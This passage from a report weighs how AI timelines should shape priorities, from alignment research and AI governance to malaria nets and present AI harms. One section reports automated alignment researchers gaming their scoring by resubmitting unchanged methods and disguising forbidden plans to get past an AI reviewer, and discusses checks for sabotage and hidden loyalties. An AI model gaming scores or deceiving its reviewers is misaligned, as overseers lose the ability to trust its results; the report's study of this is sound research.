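Ord's point about nearsightedness is also an objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse, because people who try to prepare for a century of change may choose the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even someone trying hard in 1925 to predict the next hundred years could not have come close to foreseeing many of the main challenges.

Forethought has already changed its mind about one of its priorities. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that space governance offered unusually pressing opportunities because governments were discussing a new treaty. Forethought's later list of projects still includes an institute for space governance, but Forethought is much less confident in it than in the other ideas, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion. Anyone who had moved into space law because of the earlier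 paper would have reason to be less sure of that choice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people should favour preparations that would help with many possible problems or look good in many possible futures. More competent officials would be useful in a pandemic or a financial crisis, even if nobody builds superintelligence. Ord makes a similar point about money and political influence, which people can redirect once they understand the threat better. He also allows for some early research on specific risks, because it may be the only way to find out whether a risk is real.

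MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of the preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary, while waiting for certainty would leave no time to prepare. This argument seems right for training civil servants or funding a few experts on digital minds, but it is much less convincing for regulations that slow AI down or for spreading chip production across many countries. Those measures could be very expensive if the intelligence explosion never comes, so they need stronger evidence than the cheaper ones.

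### Whether cheap AI labour makes early work unnecessary

Another objection is that today's human effort hardly matters because AI will soon be able to do years of research in a few days for very little money. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea on alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

Working with Anthropic, they built automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them repair ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the existing research, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared its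 score with the others. Another copy of Claude read the code in advance and rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used the test data.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. For example, a method that raises a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. They used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also disqualified methods that significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

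Anthropic reports that the automated researchers made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared these results with ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The humans worked on seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

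Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test an idea and revise it, whereas the best automated method was the top scorer of roughly 150, so its score probably includes some luck. The size of the lead also depends heavily on which results are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

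Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. The AI figures exclude the cost of the processors used for training, but the comparison supports the claim that AI labour will be cheap.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to what people hope for when they talk of leaving alignment to AI. But Chen and colleagues measured success with the same automated audit that Sonnet was optimising for, and they measured only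 the ten faults.

The objection is therefore strongest for faults that someone has already identified and can measure. If a fault has no benchmark, automated researchers have nothing to optimise, and Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not improve it generally. People may have to build several good tests for a fault before cheap automated labour becomes useful. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the repairs had damaged abilities outside the three they tested. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title fits the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

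Supervision would also have to improve. Chen and colleagues found that their automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that their automated researchers were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

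Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why automating alignment research could create false confidence even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Someone eventually has to combine the evidence and judge whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. There is no known correct answer to check that judgement against, and releasing the system to test it could be dangerous. Developers train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

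Copies of the same AI may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still 10%, and the other nine studies raise confidence without reducing the risk.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI better at such judgements. Developers could train it on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Both approaches have serious unsolved problems, so it would be unwise to assume that cheap AI labour will be trustworthy when people most need it. It makes sense to leave much of the search for repairs to AI, but people should start deciding now what to test and how much evidence to require before trusting a new system.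 Cheap AI labour also can't give the winner of a race a reason to share power, however cheap it becomes.

### What to do now and what to leave until later

The main proposals that MacAskill and Moorhouse make, with their reasons for not waiting, include:

| Work to do now | Reason not to wait |
|---|---|
| Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries | Once a small group has extreme power, it is hard to take it away |
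| Agree on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers | If each advance is modest, people may not agree that anything serious is happening until it is too late |
| Organise AI researchers who will refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines | They will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs |
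| Improve model specifications | Early standards may shape the behaviour of superintelligent advisers |
| Let public servants use advanced AI, and train them | New rules, habits and trust take time |
| Study what rights digital beings should have | Early laws may last, and almost nobody has worked on the question |
| Seek limits on claims to resources in space | The first country or company to take them might gain a permanent advantage |

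Forethought's later list begins with a proposal for an independent organisation that would test how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations and whether they follow their published specifications. It also proposes checking AI systems for sabotage and hidden loyalties, and making deals with systems that may be misaligned. These deals would reward the systems if they admit they are misaligned and help with alignment before anyone builds a more dangerous successor.

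MacAskill and Moorhouse would also like to slow the intelligence explosion, for example through mandatory safety tests before companies release new models. They think such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they might help the countries that ignored them. They also suggest that starting the explosion earlier could make its fastest period less extreme, because better algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden burst of improvement later. But an earlier start would leave less time for the rest of their programme, so it seems worthwhile only if a slower peak matters more than extra years of preparation.

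They would postpone the search for drug candidates. They would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that can change what people want, because both will probably come late in the explosion. They still want a few people to become experts in these two technologies early, since both could affect other problems that can't wait.

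## The case for dealing with present problems whatever the date

People who work on malaria or on discrimination by software rarely check AI forecasts first, and there are four arguments that they don't need to. Transformative AI may arrive late or never. If it does arrive, it can't undo what people have already suffered. Victims may have a right to help now, whatever the forecast. And a society that neglects its present problems may handle advanced AI worse. Only the first argument depends on the date, so someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 can reject it and still accept the other three.

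### Why arrival may be late, or never happen

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that Kurzweil's predictions were much too early. He accepted that known physics allows superintelligent machines, and he shared Kurzweil's wish to end disease and death. But he argued that people still need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change despite these possibilities. If forced to guess, he would have put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

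Aaronson's main reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that they must answer first, and to distrust any estimate of how long the hard one will take. He added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one.

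Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Yudkowsky wrote that aeroplanes and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. His reply has held up better than Aaronson's guess. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that by November 2022 Aaronson had taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. But if people can't tell whether a technology is five or fifty years away, they also have reason to doubt confident forecasts of an early date.

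In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007), who gave the Singularity its name, considered how it might fail to happen, though he still thought it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. In one alternative, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams, the Singularity has still not happened by 2040 because programmers never learn to make full use of faster computers. Large automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips falls, manufacturers slow down, and research that needs new computers stagnates.

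One of Vinge's warning signs was that only software engineers would be able to create software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* already describes people with no coding experience who build applications by telling an AI what they want, so Vinge's particular route to failure looks much less likely than it did in 2007.

Civilisation might also collapse before anyone builds advanced AI. Aaronson gave some weight to the Doomsday Argument, though only as a check on optimism. It holds that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so human history probably won't last much longer. Vinge feared a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, made worse by environmental stress. He thought that without a Singularity, civilisation was more likely to go through cycles of disaster and recovery than to enjoy a long golden age. On this view, war and environmental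 damage could prevent advanced AI from arriving, so it makes little sense to leave them until afterwards.

A more recent argument applies even if AI research succeeds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, like electricity, which did little for factories until owners had spent decades redesigning them around it. In a later guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

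If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecaster could correctly predict what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still be wrong about when it will change the world. Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies, because a company that uses its AI to develop better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or ministries to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere may therefore not prevent an intelligence explosion.

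A late arrival is worth preparing for even if it isn't the most likely outcome. Ord's 80% interval extends a century ahead, so if he splits the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives a 10% chance to arrival more than a century from now. Even a 10% chance justifies some of the insurance that Drum recommended.

### Harm that arrival cannot undo

WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) puts the number of malaria deaths in 2024 at 610,000, most of them children under five in Africa. If deaths continued at that rate, the total before arrival would be:

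- 610,000 × 5 = 3.05 million, if transformative AI arrives in five years
- 610,000 × 15 = 9.15 million, if it arrives in fifteen years

Both totals optimistically assume that AI ends malaria on the day it arrives, although someone would still have to test any new drug and deliver it to remote villages. Eradicating the disease would also not reverse the deaths that had already happened.

The annual toll might also grow. Malaria cases rose by about 9 million from 2023 to 2024, and the world spent $3.9 billion on the disease, less than half the target for 2025. Scientists have confirmed or suspect resistance to malaria drugs in at least eight African countries. Mosquitoes in 48 countries have become resistant to the pyrethroid insecticides used on bed nets. If the world waited for AI, people would die in the meantime, and malaria might be harder to control by the time AI could help.

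Help can save lives within five years. WHO estimates that wider use of new tools, including vaccines and nets treated with two ingredients, helped prevent a million malaria deaths in 2024. AllAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), a report from the charity Malaria Consortium, gives the country's malaria deaths as about 3,500 in 2024 and just under 2,000 in 2025, a fall of 44%. The charity also claims a fall of almost 60% among children under five, but its figures, from just over 2,200 deaths to about 1,300, give a fall of about 41%. One year of data from one country can't show which measures worked, but it does show how quickly the number of deaths can change.

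Advanced AI could make a slow project useless if it arrives early, but its arrival wouldn't reduce the value of a bed net that prevents a death this year. Suppose a donor can pay for nets that will prevent 200 deaths within two years. The same money could instead pay for laboratory research that would prevent 50 deaths a year from the tenth year until AI produces something at least as good.

| Arrival | Deaths prevented by nets | Deaths prevented by research |
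|---|---|---|
| In 30 years | 200 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
| In 15 years | 200 | 5 × 50 = 250 |
| In 5 years | 200 | 0 |

If advanced AI arrives in thirty years, the nets prevent a fifth as many deaths as the research. If it arrives in fifteen, they prevent four-fifths as many, and if it arrives in five, only the nets prevent any. But an early date might also raise the value of work to prevent an AI catastrophe, so nets are not necessarily the best use of money whenever arrival is near.

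The date matters more if the donor counts years of life instead of deaths. Suppose a child saved today would normally live another 60 years, but transformative AI arrives in five years and has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The child can then expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 more years, a loss of about 9%. If the chance of extinction is 90%, the figure drops to 10.5 years. If AI cures most diseases instead, the child might live much longer than another 60 years. The case for saving lives now therefore remains strong unless the donor thinks an early catastrophe is very likely, and relieving pain this month is worth the same in every case.

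### Two harms linked to AI

AI already harms people in ways that more advanced AI won't undo. For example, some software turns ordinary photographs into sexual images without the subjects' consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of images that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X around New Year 2026. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so it doesn't show how many depicted real people who had not consented. Better AI might one day find and delete every copy of such an image, but by then the victim's classmates or colleagues may have seen it.

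It is less clear whether AI is keeping young people out of work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to compare young workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with other workers. In their August 2026 update, they estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers. They did not find widespread job losses across the economy.

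The rival explanation is that interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Both changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing groups of workers within the same company, since a general cut in hiring would affect them all. But this comparison can't fully rule out a cut that fell on junior programmers in particular.

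The right remedy depends on why graduates can't find jobs. If interest rates are the cause, restricting AI won't create many jobs for them, but training or help finding work might help. Whatever the cause, a graduate who can't find a first job loses pay and experience, and won't get either back even if AI makes everyone rich in 2035.

### What people owe to present victims

Deferral can also be unfair, even if it produces the best result overall. Müller and Spielkamp made this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems. They object to strong forms of longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the far future should usually count for more than its effects today.

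That view rests on the number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. If that number is 100 trillion, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives on average, over 160 times as many as malaria killed in 2024. Almost nothing that helps only people alive today could do as much good. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They also hold that people have rights that benefits to others can't simply outweigh.

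Suppose a company builds a data centre in a dry region and promises that AI will eventually solve the world's environmental problems. Even if the promise is true, the neighbours lose water to it now and never agreed to the exchange. Müller and Spielkamp point out that an AI breakthrough in energy might do nothing about water. Likewise, a company whose software produces sexual images of a schoolgirl owes her a remedy now, whatever its later products do for humanity.

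This argument is strongest against whoever caused the harm. It is less decisive for a donor who has harmed nobody and is choosing between two good causes, because people whom an AI catastrophe might kill have claims too. If AI arrives soon, most of those people are already alive. Reducing the chance that AI kills everyone in 2031 by one percentage point would save about 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average, without counting future generations. The criticism of longtermism is therefore much weaker when arrival is near, though the doubt about the probabilities remains.

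Justice may still limit what anyone can do for the sake of the future. A government might reasonably spend more on AI safety than on compensating people who lost their benefits because of a faulty welfare algorithm, but it can't justly refuse to restore those benefits on the grounds that superintelligence might come in five years.

### How neglected harms could weaken a society

Some present harms could also make an AI catastrophe more likely. Müller and Spielkamp describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weaker democracy can't coordinate, and a society that can't coordinate fails to deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention. Similarly, one respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, said the top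 misconception about catastrophic risk is that the danger comes from rogue AI and not from slow structural harms that accumulate.

Better safeguards against false election information from chatbots would help voters now and might also matter a great deal later. Before regional elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots' safeguards against false information and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. If voters can't find out who is standing or what the candidates have done, they may choose worse leaders, perhaps including those who will have to deal with an intelligence explosion.

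The chain is a hypothesis, and Müller and Spielkamp say that the idea of a bias against such complicated risks needs more empirical research. Long chains can also seem more likely than they are. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance. But a single harm may weaken society in several ways at once, so that figure could be too low.

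Among work on present harms, this argument favours protecting courts, elections and public trust, which governments will need when they make decisions about advanced AI. Treating malaria probably does less for those decisions, so the best reason to do it is still the benefit to patients.

### Whether talk of superintelligence distracts people

Critics often go further and claim that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu urged readers to recognise the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander, who quoted this in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, compared the argument to saying that nobody should worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already causing hurricanes. Alexander is right that a present harm is no evidence against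 a future one, but people's attention could still be limited, as Acemoglu's argument assumes.

The dispute grew in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written "Stochastic Parrots", an influential criticism of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. A few months later, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines.

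A vivid story may be easier to discuss. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful thought experiments, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Müller and Spielkamp also see a commercial motive, since a company that talks about distant dangers can look responsible while it avoids blame for what its products do today.

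*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on whether such stories make people care less about present harms. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

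Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
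|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If existential headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only the rating of impact in May is. That effect was close to statistically significant even after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, but it disappeared in the larger June experiment. After the correction, the only clear effect in the table is the increase of 0.18 in February. If anything, reading about extinction made those participants think AI was more capable of causing ordinary harm as well. In June, people in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

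The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that readers who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant saw only five headlines. Participants could also give every harm a high score, so the ratings don't show how newspapers or parliaments would divide limited space and time among them.

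*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The review treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether regulators and funders become distracted.

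### When concerns compete

In a second post from 2021, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander applied the economist's distinction between complements and substitutes to worries. People who learn that police officers fake evidence will probably worry more about police brutality too, so these worries are complements. Worries about obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants hardly affect each other. Two worries are substitutes if more of one leaves people with less of the other.

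Alexander thought it suspicious that critics treated near-term and long-term AI risk as substitutes when they rarely treated similar pairs that way. He claimed that nobody tells people to stop worrying about nuclear war because of the civil war in Ethiopia, or to stop preparing for pandemics because people are dying of pneumonia. That seems too strong, since people do sometimes argue that governments should spend less on preparing for rare disasters and more on ordinary hospitals. But his main point stands, because two concerns can share a subject without competing.

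He accepted that money can work differently, since a charity with a fixed budget for disability has less to spend on practical support if it funds research into cures. But he argued that most money for long-term AI risk in 2021 came from people whose main interest was preventing extinction. If the Long-Term Future Fund stopped supporting AI research, it would probably fund work on nuclear war or pandemics rather than on biased algorithms. Critics who wanted to move the money to present harms were therefore likely to be disappointed.

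This was a good description of a few donors in 2021, but the range of funders has since grown. Müller and Spielkamp list $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and the UK's Alignment Project, whose backers include governments. A government could spend the same money on courts or schools. A company's safety team also has one budget and limited staff. If its engineers spend a month testing whether a model hides its goals, they can't spend that month stopping it from producing sexual images. The two concerns therefore compete for money and staff within governments and companies, even if newspaper readers who worry about one don't worry less about the other.

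Some of the conflict is also social. Häggström reports that Aaronson, when new to the field, assumed "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, then discovered that the two communities despised each other. If each side thinks the other's work is worthless, it will see every grant to the other as a waste, even when it would never have received the money itself.

### Careers and planning horizons

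The clearest evidence that a forecast can take resources away from other problems concerns careers. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had continued to study many others. It changed its approach mainly because it thought that AGI by 2030 had become plausible and that there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

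80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that other problems "will be more neglected" as a result. Its job board could continue to list other jobs without losing many AI ones, though 80,000 Hours set a higher bar for them. But each article its writers produced about another problem would take the place of one about AI. They would still cover problems that AI might make worse, such as engineered pandemics.

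This is a loss for the neglected fields, but it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours made a mistake. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than on climate change, so another capable person may make more difference in AI. In 2008 Aaronson instead thought that a few people should devote their lives to the Singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroids, and that their work left everyone else with less need to. That was reasonable when he expected human-level AI to take centuries, but now that it could arrive within a decade, a few thousand people seems a small number.

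80,000 Hours also said that it was making a bet that might be wrong, and that not everyone should work on AI. If advanced AI arrives late, the world will need people who have already spent years learning about other problems.

In his letter about 2025, the technology writer Dan Wang complained more broadly that effective altruists used to be famous for thinking about the very long run, but many now worry about what AI will do within a year or so. He expects history to continue long after the dates in their forecasts. A shorter planning horizon mainly threatens slow projects, such as training scientists or building institutions, which people would miss most if advanced AI arrived late.

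### Measures that serve both concerns

Some people have tried to end the quarrel by finding work that helps on both timescales. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that the divide between the two camps is a mistake because their problems are connected. For example, learning to explain why an AI system refused someone a loan may help people explain why a far more powerful system recommends a military strike. A regulator that learns to inspect today's systems will also have trained staff when more dangerous ones appear.

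In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate without first settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. The camps could agree in this way on a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. One might want the rule because victims need evidence when they seek compensation, and the other because a small escape from a test environment could warn of a larger one.

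Such an agreement can break down once someone has to put the rule into practice. If the regulator has ten inspectors and receives a thousand reports, the two groups will disagree again about whether to look first at discrimination in hiring or at AI agents that evade their controls. They may also want opposite rules about who can have a copy of a powerful model. Outside researchers need access to examine it for bias, but someone who fears it could help build a biological weapon will want as few copies as possible.

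Müller and Spielkamp think work on accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other in theory, but they doubt that cooperation can last while one side uses a method that gives extinction so much weight that it always overrides present harms when the two conflict. Their criticism applies to people who follow such calculations strictly. Someone who worries about superintelligence because it might arrive in five years and kill people now alive can value the same things as AlgorithmWatch and disagree mainly about how likely that is.

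Shared measures also apply only to harms that involve AI. A reporting rule for AI companies does not protect children from malaria, so a donor who cares about both problems still has to decide how to divide money between bed nets and work on aligning a superintelligence.

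## How much an earlier date changes the value of work

A donor choosing between bed nets and laboratory research, or a graduate choosing between a job and another degree, has to decide how much to discount a benefit that is years away. The discount depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive before the benefit does, and on how much of the benefit would remain afterwards.

### A formula for later benefits

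The formula here is this report's own. Take a benefit due in year t and multiply it by:

S(t) + (1 − S(t))k

S(t) is the chance that arrival has not happened by year t, and k is the share of the benefit that survives arrival. People get the whole benefit if arrival hasn't happened by year t and the share k if it has. The formula averages the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

The pension repair that kept 58% of its value fits this pattern, with S at 0.3 and k at 0.4.

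In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord converts Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the present term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. S is therefore 72% when the present term ends in January 2029, 37% in January 2033 and 24% in January 2037. The table shows how much of a benefit's value remains.

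| Benefit due | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 72% | 86% | 97% |
| Early 2033 | 37% | 69% | 94% |
| Early 2037 | 24% | 62% | 92% |

If benefits that come after advanced AI arrives have no value (k = 0), a benefit due in early 2037 has to be about four times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same. If they keep half their value (k = 0.5), it has to be only 1.6 times as large. When a project produces benefits over many years, the formula applies to each year's benefit separately. A school programme that produced equal benefits on the three dates would keep 44% of its value with k at 0 and 72% with k at 0.5.

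Ord's median is 2038, so on his forecast a benefit due that year keeps 50% of its value if k is 0 and 75% if k is 0.5. His forecast differs from Kokotajlo's partly because Kokotajlo's threshold concerns only what AI can do, while Ord's also includes its effects on the world. Hospitals and ministries may take years to use what an AI company has built. If Kokotajlo's AI needed four years to change a field, the right figure for a benefit due in that field in early 2037 would be the 37% for early 2033.

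One reader of the Forethought essay objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI are vague and might happen years apart. Ord agreed, but said a precise threshold would be less useful. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, he would then have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for solving alignment. The date might also depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans. In the formula, the relevant threshold is whatever event ends the benefit, which can differ between fields.

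The value of k often matters more than the date. With k at 0.5, replacing Kokotajlo's forecast with Ord's raises the value of a benefit due in about ten years from 62% to about 75%. Keeping Kokotajlo's forecast and increasing k from 0 to 0.5 raises it from 24% to 62%. A ten-point rise in S raises the result by 10 × (1 − k) points, so the date matters most for work that arrival would make worthless (k = 0) and not at all for work that would keep its full value (k = 1).

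This is useful because forecasts change often. Kokotajlo's group has moved towards earlier dates since Ord wrote. If this shift halved S for early 2037 to 12%, a benefit with k at 0 would lose half its remaining value. With k at 0.5, the remaining value would drop only from 62% to 56%.

### How much of a benefit survives

Estimating k is hard because it is an average over very different futures. Suppose arrival has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of producing AI that solves the problem anyway, and a 40% chance of leaving the problem as it was. The work matters only in the last case, so k is 0.4. k also depends on the time between arrival and the work's benefit. If a research project is due to finish in 2037, AI that arrives in 2027 has ten years to overtake it, while AI that arrives in late 2036 has a few weeks.

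Finding drug candidates has a low k, because AI may soon find equally good ones. Some research may keep more of its value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short post on alignment, argues that people can later hand an unfinished research programme to AIs, and that without such a programme they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. This is plausible for choosing a direction, but it may be less true of detailed ideas, since Anthropic's automated researchers did no better when they started from a human proposal.

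For some benefits, k may even be above 1. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) points out that if AI leads to better medicine and people live perhaps ten years longer, preventing childhood harms that are hard to reverse, such as malnutrition or brain damage from lead, becomes more valuable. Suppose a child who escapes lead poisoning would benefit for 60 years without AI and 70 years with it. Then k is 70/60, or about 1.17. A 10% chance that arrival kills everyone would lower k to roughly 1.05. If AI made the damage repairable, k would fall much further, because poisoned children would catch up.

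An earlier date could instead strengthen the case for spending on poor people's health now. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the grantmaker generally expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for such giving, which is a reason to spend a fixed budget sooner. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, but AI was only a secondary reason. It mainly did so because it expected more money to become available from its own funder and from others, so we can infer little from the size of the increase about how much timelines should matter.

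An earlier post, *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, modelled the same choice. It weighted each year's benefit by the chance that AGI had not yet arrived, which is the formula above with k = 0. In its main example, the best fast project, such as pain relief, does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, such as education, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Moving the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030 shifted the best mix of spending towards fast projects. The model also included a 50% chance that funders would get a year's warning, in which case they would spend all their remaining money on fast projects. The post presents the model as an illustration and notes that its results are sensitive to the inputs.

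One commenter thought it "almost seems like parody" for a funder who believes AGI is imminent to rush money into quick relief instead of trying to influence the AI. That objection is fair when the funder has a good way to influence it. The formula can't settle the matter because it covers only benefits that AGI's arrival might reduce.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's main advice in the Forethought essay is to plan for a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so someone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone whose estimate falls outside it sees the matter less clearly. In 2023 the forecasters Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each predicted when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs. Their median dates were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a great deal.

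In Kokotajlo's forecast, the next presidential term is the most likely one for AI to arrive. Anyone who assumed it would arrive then would have a 65% chance of being wrong, and would be unprepared for an earlier or later date. Ord also worries that officials will pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he thinks waiting for certainty would be a mistake.

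Ord distinguishes hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI from betting on it. Hedging means putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. Betting means acting as though it will happen. If a funder sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years, spending 35% of the budget on that possibility would be a hedge, while spending 95% would be a bet that leaves almost nothing for the 80% chance that it doesn't happen. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more. He suspects that some people who already work on AI risk have started to bet, although he says it is hard to know everything they are working on.

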